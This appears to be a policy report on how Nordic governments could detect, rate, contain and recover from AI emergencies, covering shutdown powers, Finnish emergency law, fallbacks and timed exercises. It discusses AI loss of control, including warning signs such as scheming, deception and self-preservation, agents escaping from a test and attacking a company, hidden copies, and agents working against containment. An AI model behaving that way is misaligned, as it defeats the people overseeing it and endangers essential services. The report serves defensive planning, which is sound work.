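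*The Nordic Tighten Cyber Defences* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 25 November 2026 Iceland began using a response plan for attacks on essential computer systems. The plan brings together computer security specialists, the authorities that handle major emergencies and the organisations that run the affected systems. A proposed AI crisis plan for Australia would address the same problem, and Australia's crisis framework already names a lead minister for each listed hazard. Adding AI to such a list takes little work and avoids an argument over who leads in the first hours of an emergency.

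### Getting the warning

The first warning of an AI emergency may come from a developer, a victim, a foreign cyber centre or a worried employee. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the US government could learn of trouble sooner if officials regularly interviewed employees of frontier developers, placed inspectors inside the companies as nuclear regulators do, and staffed a hotline with people who can recognise an AI emergency. In the paper's loss-of-control scenario, some employees are alarmed by a new model but don't know whom to contact.

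A Nordic government can staff a hotline and make sure AI developers have the number, even though it cannot put inspectors in a Californian company. Formal reports may come too late. The EU's voluntary code of practice gives developers two days to report even a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

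A series of attacks on supermarket freezers shows how a warning can cross borders in time. On 11 and 12 October 2026, attackers accessed the refrigeration controls of about 700 shops in France and changed the defrosting settings so that the equipment became too warm. French authorities reported large losses of food and at least 15 fires. Finland's cyber centre learned of the attacks and searched the country for similar controls that outsiders could reach over the internet. The centre's specialists began contacting the owners on 13 October, according to Teige.

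Attackers still damaged equipment in Finland a few weeks later. Juha Tretjakov, a specialist at the centre, says in Demokraatti's *Kyberturvallisuuskeskus* (2026) that a few dozen devices in Finland were openly exposed at the time of the French attacks, and that the situation could have been clearly worse without the warning. On 6 November the centre confirmed the damage and said preparation and quick action had prevented greater losses. It did not say how many sites were affected, according to *Finland Confirms Refrigeration Cyberattacks* (Teige, 2026).

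There is good evidence that Finland's warning arrived and that people acted on it. The evidence that it limited the damage is weaker, because it comes from the agency that gave the warning and includes no count of damaged sites. Sweden also warned its operators beforehand, yet a government briefing on 10 November described several thousand vulnerable devices that outsiders could still reach. Finland may have done better partly because it had only a few dozen devices to deal with.

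The attacks reached at least 12 European countries, according to Daily Baltic's *Cyberattacks on supermarket fridges expose infrastructure vulnerabilities* (2026). France blamed a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard for the attacks on French shops. The case is relevant whether or not the attackers used AI, because a warning about escaped AI agents would probably pass between the same cyber centres.

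Eight Nordic and Baltic countries want to make this kind of warning faster. Their cyber authorities met in Copenhagen on 30 November to work on the Nordic-Baltic Cyber Consortium, which Denmark coordinates and the EU helps to fund. The countries already exchange information, and they plan to build a shared system in which national specialists can compare information and identify threats.

Warnings about AI would need different information. The Finnish centre could search the internet for one manufacturer's refrigeration controls, but it cannot search for hospitals whose referral software contains a particular model. A warning about a faulty model has to name the version and describe the errors, and each country needs its own register of the services that use the model. A warning about escaped agents should describe the traces they leave, and the centre should send it through a channel the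 agents are unlikely to be reading.

### Confirming what has happened

Governments have little agreed guidance on when to treat a worrying report as an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, found no common framework for analysing loss of control and no clear threshold for an emergency response. It also found that developers' safety frameworks differed on when to escalate. The study recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and that developers set clear escalation procedures.

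*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposes such criteria. It borrows a method that intelligence services use to watch for an impending attack. Its seven warning signs are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, competently pursuing the wrong goal, and gradually drifting from safe behaviour.

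The warning levels based on these signs run from 0 to 5. At level 1, the behaviours appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 covers several incidents with a consistent pattern. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment or measurable harm. At level 5, control mechanisms have failed, corrections do not work and people are suffering harm on a large scale.

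This scale works for tracking danger over months, as Britain's terrorism threat level does, but it would be awkward to use on the day of an incident. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July came from a test, which suggests level 1. But they attacked a real company, and an official who counted that as measurable harm could choose level 4. The scale also covers only loss of control, so it would not apply to a three-month outage.

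The cyber centre has to find out whether a failure is real and whether separate cases share a cause. For a suspected malfunction, staff can give the model a set of old cases with known answers and compare its answers with those it gave before the last update. If several organisations find the same errors, they probably have the same fault. For escaped agents, the best evidence is likely to be the developer's records and the logs of the computers involved. Analysts should do this work without using the suspect model.

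Confirmation also needs a deadline. After two hours, say, the centre could announce a provisional severity level and correct it as it learns more. Without a deadline, each organisation may wait for somebody else to be certain.

### Severity levels

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite the US government's Cyber Incident Severity Schema as a useful reference. It rates individual incidents from 0 to 5 by their likely harm to public health and safety, national security, the economy, foreign relations, civil liberties or public confidence. From level 3 upwards, US agencies treat an incident as significant and coordinate their response through a joint group. The last column of the table lists suggested responses to an AI failure at each level.

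| Level | Likely harm on the US scale | Suggested response to an AI failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 Baseline | Unproven or trivial | The organisation keeps a record |
| 1 Low | Unlikely | The organisation deals with it and tells its supplier |
| 2 Medium | Possible | The cyber centre asks other users of the model to check for the same fault |
| 3 High | Demonstrable | The centre brings in the affected ministries and warns neighbouring countries; services prepare their fallbacks; one authority starts informing the public |
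| 4 Severe | Significant | The centre can order essential services to stop using the model; ministries start fallbacks and release reserves |
| 5 Emergency | Imminent threat to large-scale infrastructure, the government's stability or lives | The government decides whether to suspend data centres or use emergency powers |

Officials could argue for hours over whether a harm is "demonstrable" or "significant". The levels would be more precise if they were tied to each essential service's tolerable outage. For example, an incident could reach level 3 when any essential service has to use its fallback, and level 4 when a service is likely to exceed its tolerable outage or produce dangerous decisions.

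The rating should reflect an incident's likely effects as well as its effects so far. When the developer calls the cyber centre in the loss-of-control scenario, the agents have affected only research and IT services, which would suggest a low level. But the hosting company's customers include hospitals and a water utility, so the centre should start at level 3 and lower the rating if it finds the agents cannot reach the hospitals or the utility.

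### Whether an AI failure would be a legal emergency

A level 5 incident would not automatically be an emergency under Finnish law. To use the Emergency Powers Act, the government first declares a state of emergency in cooperation with the president. It then issues a decree listing the powers it wants, and Parliament decides whether the decree stays in force. Tuukka Brunila, a researcher in emergency law, describes this procedure in the University of Turku's *Reforming Emergency Practices in Finland*. Finland first used the act, which dates from 1991, in March 2020 during the COVID-19 pandemic. The first powers took effect two days after the declaration.

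The act lists six grounds for an emergency:

- An armed attack on Finland, or something equally serious.
- A considerable threat of such an attack.
- A particularly serious threat to people's livelihoods or the economy that endangers vital functions.
- A particularly serious major accident.
- A dangerous and very widespread infectious disease.
- A hybrid threat, which covers acts, events and threats that paralyse vital functions or endanger society to a similar degree.

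The last ground dates from 2022, and Brunila (2025) notes that amendments to the list have widened the concept of an emergency. None of the grounds mentions AI, but several depend mainly on how much damage an event does, so a severe enough AI failure could qualify.

The misuse scenario comes closest to justifying a declaration, since attacks that stopped power, banking and health care in the same week could well meet the hybrid ground, particularly if a hostile state were involved. The long outage might count as a threat to the economy, but only if it endangered vital functions. A country with good fallbacks would therefore, rightly, have less legal reason to declare an emergency.

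The other two scenarios fit less well. In the shared malfunction, organisations can stop using the model and correct their decisions with ordinary powers. Early in the loss-of-control scenario, little has stopped working, so the government would have to show that the agents posed an immediate and particularly serious danger. It might not be able to do so until the best time for containment had passed.

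A declaration might not provide the right powers either. In Sisäministeriö (2026), Finland's interior ministry supports a draft act's powers to requisition property and require people to perform services. These powers could supply a hospital with staff or a cyber centre with computers, but they could not make a foreign developer restore a model or explain what its agents are doing.

The government sent its bill for the new act to Parliament on 5 November 2026 (Teige 2026, *Finland's Crisis Powers*). The committee draft on which the bill was based kept the basic procedure but made a declaration conditional on an actual need for extra powers. Under the draft, as summarised in *Valmiuslaki MMM:n hallinnonalalla* (Ukkonen 2026), authorities may use extra powers only when their regular powers cannot control the situation, and only as far as is necessary and proportionate.

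As Parliament considers the bill, members could ask the Ministry of Justice to clarify which powers, if any, apply to AI models and cloud services. In its comments on the draft, the Social Democratic parliamentary group called the economic ground in the current act too open and broad (Sosiaalidemokraattinen eduskuntaryhmä, 2026). If Parliament narrows that ground, a long AI outage will be harder to fit under it. *Government proposal to Parliament for a Emergency Powers Act* (Oikeusministeriö, 2025) also covers essential communication services, but a hosted AI model is not obviously one of these.

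They could also ask who decides for Åland, an autonomous group of islands that runs its own health care. Åland's government complains that the Finnish government did not reach agreement with it on any of the bill's provisions about the islands (Smeds 2026, in *LR*).

### China's emergency plan

According to Zhang and colleagues, China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas that need monitoring and prevention. In September 2025 TC260, a national standards committee, issued emergency guidance for companies that provide generative AI services. The guidance sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. It also follows the four phases of China's general emergency law: prevention, monitoring, rescue and rebuilding.

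This approach has a clear advantage over Finland's because it places AI failures in a system that officials already use for floods and epidemics, so they do not have to debate whether such failures belong there. Finland could get much of the same benefit without changing its emergency law by adding AI failure to the tasks in its security strategy and naming a coordinating ministry.

But naming AI in a plan does not settle how to respond to an emergency. Zhang and colleagues find that China's existing rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that its preparations for AI catastrophes are underdeveloped. Their own proposal is mainly preventive, with developers committing in advance to particular safeguards once a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. They compare this to building codes that stop fires from starting, as opposed to fire escapes. The American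 proposals offer more guidance for an official who has to decide at short notice whether to stop a model.

### Ordering a shutdown

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), the most detailed of these proposals, divides loss of control into two kinds. In adversarial incidents, an AI system works against attempts to control it. In accidental incidents, no person or AI system intends harm, but systems interact too fast for people to intervene, as in a stock market crash caused by trading programs.

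Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidental incidents. Operators set up these automatic cut-offs in advance and can easily reset them, like the rules that halt US share trading when prices plunge. For adversarial incidents, he recommends escalation, in which officials take increasingly severe steps, each with approval from a higher level, and keep every step in place until they have verified that the danger is over.

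Gruetzemacher also defines three classes of containment. Class 0 affects one data centre at most. Class 1 restricts data centres, networks or robots more widely. Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure such as the power supply, which could harm billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water. He therefore reserves it for cases where humanity is about to lose control altogether. A Nordic government preparing for incidents like those of 2026 should concentrate on class 0 and the milder class 1 measures.

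The distinction between accidents and adversaries is the weak point, because responders may not know for days which they face. Gruetzemacher's framework omits detection and verification. Until the cause is clear, it is safer to combine the two approaches by cutting the system off quickly, as in an accident, and then requiring proof before restarting it, as with an adversary.

An official should need stronger evidence to order a shutdown that would cause more disruption. Any organisation should be able to stop using a model without asking permission. The person on shift should need only a reasonable suspicion to do this, because the organisation can start its own fallback and most of the disruption stays within the organisation.

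Suspending a model in every essential service needs stronger evidence, such as a warning from the developer or the same fault at two unrelated organisations. The cyber centre could order the suspension after asking the ministries which fallbacks are ready. If a service cannot run without the model, its ministry could ask for an exemption and have staff check every decision the model makes while the exemption lasts.

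The government should decide whether to suspend a whole data centre, because many of the centre's customers may have nothing to do with the failure. Before deciding, ministers should see evidence that narrower measures have failed or would take too long, and a list of the essential services that run on the site. In the loss-of-control scenario, isolating the machines running the agents would be better than closing the hosting company and cutting off the hospitals that use it.

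A Finnish order would also apply only in Finland. The government could forbid Finnish hospitals to use a model and order a data centre in Finland to stop running it, but copies elsewhere would keep running. To stop those, the government would have to ask the developer or another government, which is one reason to have a contact on duty at all hours.

An order to stop AI agents is no use if the operator cannot carry it out. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), who drew up research priorities at a meeting in Singapore, include interruptibility among ten principles for managing AI agents. They report that some of the principles are fairly easy to implement, but that methods for systems of several agents are still being researched. A company that cannot show it can stop its agents should not use them in an essential service.

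Containment can be very disruptive even when it works. On 10 November Lithuania's customs authority found unauthorised activity in its systems and cut their connections. Individuals and small businesses that used its online portal had the most difficulty, while companies that file declarations for others could fall back on separate systems. According to Teige, the authority announced on 1 December, three weeks later, that users could log in to the portal again with digital certificates.

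Better fallbacks let officials suspend a model on weaker evidence of danger. As a rough example, suppose suspending a model for a day costs €10 million in delayed work, while leaving a dangerous fault in place for that day would cost €100 million. Suspension is then worthwhile if the chance of a dangerous fault is above 10%. If better fallbacks cut the cost of suspension to €2 million, the threshold falls to 2%. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if they know society can cope with it.

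### Keeping services running and informing the public

Ministries should send the order to suspend a model together with the order to start the fallbacks. Unless the danger is immediate, organisations can switch at different times. A benefits agency could stop using the model at once, while an emergency centre takes an hour to call in more dispatchers. Each ministry should then report every few hours how much of their normal work its services are doing, so the government can send staff where the gap is largest.

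Gruetzemacher wants circuit breakers to fail safe, so that an AI system disconnects if its breaker breaks down. This is right for an agent that can move money or change software. But disconnecting a tool that helps dispatchers is safe only if they can work without it, so a dispatch service should test its fallback before it installs the breaker.

Fallback services may also face far more traffic than usual. On 11 September attackers sent more than 86 million requests to the Estonian service that checks people's identities for public bodies, over 100 times its normal load. Filters blocked more than 90% of them, but the rest still caused delays and short interruptions. A service that blocks 90% of 100 times its normal traffic still has to handle ten times the usual amount. A phone line could be overloaded without an attack if everyone who normally uses an AI assistant rings it instead.

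Authorities also need a reliable way to reach the public. On 15 May 2026 Finnish authorities told people in the Uusimaa region to stay indoors because of a possible drone threat, and many people there heard about it from others or the media. Valtioneuvosto's *Vaaratiedotteesta annettua lakia muutetaan* (2026) describes how the interior ministry then started work on changing the law to allow warnings by cell broadcast, which reaches every phone in a chosen area. The government aimed to have the system in use in November, according to Demokraatti's *Valiokunta kuittasi vaaratiedotelakia koskevan esityksen* (2026).

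Cell broadcast would suit an attack that cut off power or emergency calls in one region. It would be less useful for a shared malfunction that caused wrong benefit decisions, because the people affected would live all over the country and most of their neighbours would be unaffected. The agency should contact the people affected directly, through a channel they can verify, and tell them whether they need to do anything.

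The lead authority should also avoid guessing about the cause. It can say "We have switched off the system that sorts referrals because it made errors", which remains accurate even if sabotage later turns out to have caused the errors. Announcing too early that an AI system has escaped could cause panic, and denying it too early would make people less likely to believe the next statement.

### Recovering without restarting the failure

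Gruetzemacher places a step he calls threat neutralisation between containment and recovery. If responders reconnect a system before removing the danger, the emergency begins again. After an accident, switching off the mechanism that made the systems interact badly may be enough. After an adversarial incident, responders may have to search for hidden copies. Gruetzemacher recommends restarting systems in a limited "safe mode" until those checks are complete.

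Repairing the original flaw may not be enough, as a recent case in Norway shows. A weakness in a Microsoft service that connects computer programs affected two energy companies, Equinor and Skagerak Energi. Anyone who had copied the programs' access codes might still have been able to use them after the repair, so on 23 November Norway's security authority told affected organisations to replace the codes and disable the old ones. The authority had no evidence of disruption to energy deliveries. After agents escape, organisations should likewise wait to reconnect anything until they have replaced every password and access code the agents could have seen.

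An order suspending a model should state the conditions for ending the suspension, such as correct results on a set of test cases and a week of use with staff checking the answers. Officials are then less likely to leave a useful model off indefinitely because nobody wants to take responsibility for restarting it, or to restart it too early because the backlog is growing.

### The case for and against powers granted in advance

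An AI failure could spread across several sectors in the time it takes to pass a law, so governments that wait for a crisis before asking for the powers they need may get them too late. Without a clear power, officials might also put informal pressure on a developer or cloud company, which would be harder for a court to review. Gruetzemacher points out that preparing for escalation is politically difficult, whereas circuit breakers can be introduced now with fairly little political difficulty.

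Needless shutdowns are a serious risk, particularly with automatic breakers. Suppose a breaker checks a system every hour and wrongly cuts it off once in 1,000 checks. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, it would cause about nine false alarms. If it acted only when two independent signals both indicated a failure, each with the same error rate, it would cause about one false alarm in 114 years. But if each signal detects 90% of real failures, requiring both would detect only 81%. Real signals are seldom fully independent, so the reduction in false alarms would be smaller. Requiring two signals might still suit an emergency line, while a more sensitive breaker might be better for a payment system facing fast-moving fraud.

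Attackers could also trigger a shutdown. If they knew that the authorities would suspend a model after two reports of the same error, they could submit two false reports, and the suspension would cause the damage. The cyber centre therefore has to check evidence at its source, for example by reproducing the error itself.

Governments may abuse the power too. A minister could suspend a popular chatbot before an election because its answers were unflattering, or use a safety order to favour a domestic company. Finland's experience in 2020 suggests the checks on a declared emergency are weaker than they appear. Brunila notes that the government declared the emergency on both pandemic and economic grounds but never used the economic powers. Parliament could vote on the decrees but had no formal role in reviewing the declaration. He warns that a declaration can rally the public behind the government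 and pressure Parliament to comply, and he wants the government to consult Parliament before declaring an emergency.

Keeping the power to suspend AI systems separate from the state of emergency is probably safest. A narrow power in ordinary law could cover AI used inside listed essential services, but not chatbots the public use to find information. The cyber centre would have to give written reasons for each order, which would end after 72 hours unless a court extended it. If an order suspended a data centre, the operator should get a hearing within a day, because the suspension would affect so many unrelated customers.

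Compensation is harder to get right. Officials might hesitate to act on a real danger if the state paid for every suspension, but firms would have a reason to hide faults if it never paid. A reasonable compromise would be for the state to pay when an order turned out to be groundless and the firm had reported the problem promptly.

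## Exercising the plan and measuring readiness

A cyber centre may have all the powers it needs to suspend a model and still take a whole morning to do it because nobody has practised. Exercises can train people or test a plan, but these aims conflict because people in training need to make mistakes and ask for help, while the organisers of a test have to withhold help and time the response. A ministry that cites an exercise as proof of readiness should be able to show that it was run as a test.

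### Four kinds of exercise

In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes a crisis and people around a table talk through what they would do. Kopustinskas, Dirginčius and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learned from Coherent Resilience Tabletop Exercises in the Baltic Region*, value these exercises as a way to bring together everyone with a stake in the energy supply. A tabletop exercise costs little and soon reveals confusion about responsibilities, such as two managers who each thought the other would decide. Its weakness is that participants can say they would switch to paper without having to show that they could.

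In a command-post exercise, crisis teams work with their usual phones and systems while controllers send them messages, called injects, on a timetable. ENISA's *Cyber Europe 2024* (2024) describes one with about 5,000 participants and 28,000 injects. The 2026 edition simulated attacks on rail and shipping on 10 and 11 June and tested the EU Cybersecurity Reserve for the first time, according to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* (2026). This format measures how fast information and decisions travel, but participants don't have to treat patients or repair substations.

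In a live exercise, people do the physical work, such as opening a shelter or sorting applications by hand.

The most convincing test is to switch off a real system and serve customers without it. Few grid operators would allow even a simulated attack on a live system, according to *Does practice make perfect?*, a conference paper from Idaho National Laboratory. The paper describes Liberty Eclipse, an American project in which power companies defend an isolated electricity system on an island in New York against a live team of attackers. Finland is building a practice environment for manufacturers for the same reason, according to *Valmistavan teollisuuden kyberuhkiin varautumiseen vahvistusta uudella harjoitusympäristöllä* (Huoltovarmuuskeskus, 2026).

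Many AI tools are easier to switch off than a power grid. A benefits agency can turn off its AI for one team on a quiet morning and turn it back on if the queue gets too long. The agency should still try the cheaper exercise formats first, because an untested fallback could harm real applicants.

### What the Nordic countries practise

TIETO, Finland's largest joint exercise for companies and authorities, has run about every two years since the late 1970s. The 2024 edition concerned energy imports and logistics. After several months of seminars and homework, the companies' crisis teams played a three-day game against an opposing side on 8–10 October. According to the organisers' own report, Huoltovarmuusorganisaatio's *TIETO24 Harjoituskertomus* (2024), 85% of respondents to the feedback survey found something to improve in their organisation's plans for disruptions. That is a strong argument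 for holding exercises, even if the most motivated participants were the most likely to respond.

The exercise also showed that crisis teams needed a way to reserve and allocate scarce resources, and that the supply agency and its network needed clearer roles. Participants gave the exercise 3.9 out of 5 for preparing them to work together, but 3.0 for its international side. The lower score matters for AI because the company that has to fix a faulty model will often be abroad.

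The TIETO26 exercise began in March 2026 with more than 180 organisations and a scenario about food supply during a long campaign of hostile influence, according to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *TIETO26 exercise strengthens cooperation in case of emergencies* (2026). Teknologiateollisuus' *TIETO26 Exercise* lists the game for October, a debriefing for November and a follow-up seminar for October 2027. A year is a reasonable time to rewrite a contract, but it is too long for a lesson about a particular AI model because a newer model will probably have replaced it by then.

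Smaller exercises cover one industry in more depth. The National Emergency Supply Agency (2026) reported in May on a project for wind power companies in which specialists broke into the systems of wind farms and operators rehearsed their response to sabotage. In late April, nearly a hundred people from logistics companies and public authorities worked through the agency's published scenario of a military attack on Finland (National Emergency Supply Agency, 2026). The logistics exercise is a good model for AI planners because any industry can practise with a published scenario. Taisto, a digital security exercise for Finnish public bodies, has already included AI as a theme, along with phishing and hybrid influence, according to the National Land Survey, which took part.

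In early September 2026, more than 2,000 people joined a two-day civil protection exercise in the Finnish city of Kuopio. In the scenario, cyberattacks had disrupted power and water, and Russia was threatening missile strikes. Conscripts learned to run a rock shelter that is normally a sports hall, and hundreds of people slept there overnight. ABC News' *Finland runs Europe's largest civil defense exercise since WWII* (2026) quotes the organiser, retired colonel Asko Muhonen, on a lesson from Ukraine. Kuopio's largest shelter holds 7,000 people, but Ukrainians sometimes have only minutes to take cover, so a simpler shelter nearby can be worth more than a strong one far away. The same applies to fallbacks for AI systems. A simple paper list on a hospital ward may do more good than an excellent backup system that takes a day to start.

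Part of the Kuopio exercise had a time limit, which is easy to check. Three universities received an alarm at 11:30, and students had half an hour to reach the shelter (Harsányi, 2026, *Európa legnagyobb polgári védelmi gyakorlatát tartotta Finnország egy sziklába vájt óvóhelyen*).

In a larger exercise that followed, more than 10,000 people from nearly 500 organisations practised evacuating civilians. The main phase began on 29 September and lasted three days. Much of the benefit may have come earlier, because the organisations had been checking their plans and meeting each other since the spring (Ilkka-Pohjalainen's *Suomessa harjoitellaan parhaillaan väestönsiirtoja valtakunnallisessa valmiusharjoituksessa* (2026)).

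Sweden planned a national total defence exercise for 2020, its first in more than thirty years. The armed forces had to postpone Aurora 20, its large field component, because of the COVID-19 pandemic. For the agencies that missed their rehearsal, the pandemic was a harder test of staffing and supplies than an exercise would have been. The next Aurora, in spring 2023, involved about 26,000 people, most of them military.

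Norway made 2026 its total defence year, which included Cold Response, an allied winter exercise that also involves civilian agencies. In a December column, *Totalforsvarsåret ble en generalprøve vi ikke besto*, Nygård-Hansen (2026) called the year a dress rehearsal that the country had failed. He pointed to one serious cyberattack after another on Norwegian organisations, and said the foreign ministry had to remind about 2,500 employees not to use their work email on dating sites. This is one man's opinion, and careless employees prove little about the exercises. But real incidents test a plan without a script, and a ministry can measure how quickly it responds to them, as it would in an exercise.

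The main phases of TIETO, the Kuopio exercise and the evacuation exercise lasted two or three days. The Norwegian Government counts a function as critical if losing it for seven days or less would endanger life, health or other basic needs. So a country that did well in all of these exercises would still not know how its staff would cope on the sixth day.

### Rehearsing AI failures

Published exercises on AI failure are fewer and are mostly tabletop discussions. In June 2024 the American cybersecurity agency CISA brought more than 50 specialists from government and industry to a Microsoft office in Virginia for a four-hour exercise on a security incident in an AI system. A second exercise in September, with about 150 people, covered a similar incident at a financial firm. CISA used both to write a guide, published in January 2025, on how companies and authorities should share information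 about such incidents.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* (2025) describes a game called the Robot Insurgency. Players acted as senior American officials during a wave of cyberattacks and didn't know at first whether a foreign state, terrorists or an uncontrolled AI system was responsible. Their choice of response depended heavily on which of these they suspected. A Nordic crisis team would have the same difficulty, so it should practise starting the fallbacks before it knows what caused the attacks.

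Other games cover years instead of days. In Intelligence Rising, players run governments and AI companies as the technology advances. In 2024, Gruetzemacher and three colleagues reviewed 43 sessions and found that races between developers were destabilising and that unexpected crises could sharply change the course of a game. Such games help ministers think about policy, but they are not designed to measure how long a hospital takes to return to working on paper.

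AI companies are rehearsing too, but partly for a different problem, public revolt. Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have privately worked through what would happen after a catastrophic AI event, according to *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), which Axios published on 9 October. They expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected it within six to twelve months.

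The planning deals mainly with the political aftermath. The planners assume that Democrats in Congress would move quickly to shut down AI, so the companies are mainly trying to educate members of Congress beforehand. OpenAI told Axios that its teams discuss a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The companies may also have private plans for helping customers recover. Still, they expect an attack on water supplies and are preparing mainly for the political aftermath, which leaves a gap that a supply agency could partly fill by inviting them to an exercise.

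### An exercise for a hospital region

The exercise below tests the shared malfunction scenario in a fictional hospital region. It borrows an idea from Cyber Europe 2022, which combined manipulated laboratory results with an attack on hospital networks, according to Tech Monitor's *ENISA's Cyber Europe 2024 tests resilience of EU energy sector* (2024). In this exercise, the false information comes from a faulty AI model rather than an attacker.

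The region has three hospitals. Its software sorts 40 referrals an hour, four of them urgent. The security team uses an AI tool to sort its alerts, and the crisis team uses another to summarise messages. All three products run on the same model, but only the procurement office knows this. On a Tuesday in February, staff are tired and some repairs are unfinished after a long power cut the week before. This detail reflects the Finnish finding that crises do more damage when they come close together.

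Controllers from another region run the exercise on a copy of the referral software, with made-up patients mixed in with old cases. Real referrals go through the normal system, and a code word stops the exercise if there is a real emergency. Staff know the week of the exercise but not the day. Everyone does their own job, including the software vendor's duty officer.

| Time | What happens | What staff have to decide |
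|---|---|---|
| 07:00 | After an overnight update, the model starts ranking one urgent referral in four too low. No alarm sounds. | Nothing yet, but the clock is running |
| 08:15 | A doctor asks why a patient with suspected cancer has had no call | Whether to look for similar cases |
| 09:30 | A second hospital finds the same kind of error | Whether the two errors have one cause |
| 10:15 | The security team's AI tool marks several suspicious log-ins as harmless | Whether to keep using the tool |
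| 11:00 | An AI summary for the crisis team leaves out the second hospital's report | Whether to go back to reading the original messages |
| 11:45 | The vendor finds no fault and advises against switching off | Whether to stop the software anyway, and who gives the order |
| 13:30 | A journalist asks whether patients are in danger | What to tell the public and the patients affected |
| 16:00 | The vendor offers a corrected version | What proof to demand before restarting |

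The events at 10:15 and 11:00 are the hardest because the responders' own tools are now misleading them. The log-ins belong to the vendor's engineers but make the fault look like an attack, and the security team can find out whose they are only by reading the logs directly. A team that trusts the 11:00 summary will believe that only one hospital has a problem.

The organisers write down the pass marks beforehand:

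- Nurses are sorting all new referrals by hand within eight hours of the first wrong ranking.
- They keep up with 40 referrals an hour until the end of Wednesday's day shift, and put at least 95% of the planted urgent cases in the right group.
- Staff stop using every tool built on the model within an hour of suspecting it.
- The vendor's duty officer answers within 30 minutes.
- By noon on Wednesday, staff have found every urgent referral that the model ranked too low.
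- Nobody restarts the software until it has ranked a set of old cases correctly.

Eight hours is the tolerable outage for this service. The figures are examples, and a real region would set its own.

### Adding up the times

The main score is the sum of detection, decision and switching times. Detection time runs from the first wrong ranking until someone recognises a common fault. Decision time runs from then until someone orders the software off, and switching time runs from that order until the fallback is handling all new referrals. The region passes if the total is no more than the tolerable outage.

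| | First run | Second run, after changes | Plain outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 4 h 10 min | 2 h | 5 min |
| Decision | 1 h 50 min | 20 min | 30 min |
| Switching | 2 h 30 min | 2 h 30 min | 2 h 30 min |
| Total | 8 h 30 min | 4 h 50 min | 3 h 5 min |
| Limit | 8 h | 8 h | 8 h |
| Result | Fails by 30 min | Passes | Passes |

In the first run, staff notice the pattern at 11:10, order the software off at 13:00 and have nurses sorting all referrals at 15:30. By 13:00 the model has ranked about six urgent patients too low. Another 100 referrals, about ten of them urgent, arrive while the nurses are getting ready. A region that has only practised outages may be overconfident because, as the last column shows, it passes easily with the same staff and forms when the software simply stops.

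Managers can also use the breakdown to decide where to spend money. Better paper forms might save half an hour of switching time, while letting the head of the referral office stop the software without calling a meeting costs nothing and saves an hour and a half of decision time.

Detection is harder to improve, because in the first run it depended on a doctor happening to phone. The office could feed the software five made-up urgent referrals an hour with known answers. If the model gets one in four wrong, it has about a 24% chance (0.75 to the fifth power) of ranking all five correctly, so the office has a 76% chance of seeing an error within an hour and a 94% chance within two. Someone has to make sure that the made-up referrals do not take up real appointments.

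One good result could be luck, so the region should repeat the exercise with a different fault and different people on shift, and plan around the slowest result instead of the average. After the changes, decision and switching together take 2 hours 50 minutes. That leaves 5 hours 10 minutes for detection, so the region would still fail the test if a fault started at ten in the evening and went unnoticed until the morning shift.

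### Assessing a whole country

An exercise covers one region or industry at a time. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, September 2025) uses mostly existing data to assess how well a whole country could withstand the misuse of AI. Simons and colleagues later adapted it to assess companies.

The framework has three categories. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely, such as how heavily a country relies on digital services. Coping capacity covers what is available just after a shock, including incident response teams and stocks of medical supplies. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training more security specialists or screening orders for synthetic DNA. For each category, assessors choose measurable indicators and fill them in from statistics, questionnaires or expert judgement. They can report the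 result as a score or a label such as "high readiness".

Gandhi and colleagues developed indicators for two risks, cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks, and tried them on Australia. Australia had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an OECD average of 4.6, and 30.5% of its businesses with ten or more employees had experienced cyber incidents, compared with 19.5%. They gave no overall score. Without a defined ideal or the same data for other countries, they could not tell whether Australia's results were good enough, but they identified areas to improve, including medical stockpiles and the government's own cybersecurity.

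Some of the trial's data was weak. An international index put Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, yet only 15% of government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. The trial used the number of Australians on GitHub, a code-sharing website, as a proxy for the number of security professionals. One entry for the national plan for chemical and biological incidents is a B-minus from the AI model Claude, which graded the plan against a NATO standard. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge these limits and present the trial as exploratory.

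The framework covers only one of the four planning scenarios, misuse. Gandhi and colleagues considered adding loss of control but found the definitions too undeveloped. They suggest adding AI failures in financial markets and over-reliance on AI later. The framework also describes a single point in time, and its indicators count plans, people and supplies but don't measure how quickly a service can switch to its fallback.

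Results from timed exercises could fill that last gap. Suppose a country lists 80 essential services that use AI. Sixty have a written fallback, 30 of those have tested it in the past year, and 18 of those restored service within the longest outage they can tolerate. Readiness would be 75% if the government counted written fallbacks, but 22.5% if it counted passed tests. Norway could publish its own count of passed tests in its yearly assessments of each critical area.

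### How exercises mislead

Organisers of exercises tend to report success. After Jyväskylä University of Applied Sciences ran Finland's national cyber exercise for security authorities in September 2024, one of its directors said the outcome indicated "an excellent standard" of expertise, according to Finland's Ministry of Transport and Communications. He may be right, but he was judging an event his own institution had run. The organisers of TIETO24 more candidly reported that they had set no quality target for their objectives and so did not grade them, relying largely on participants' feedback.

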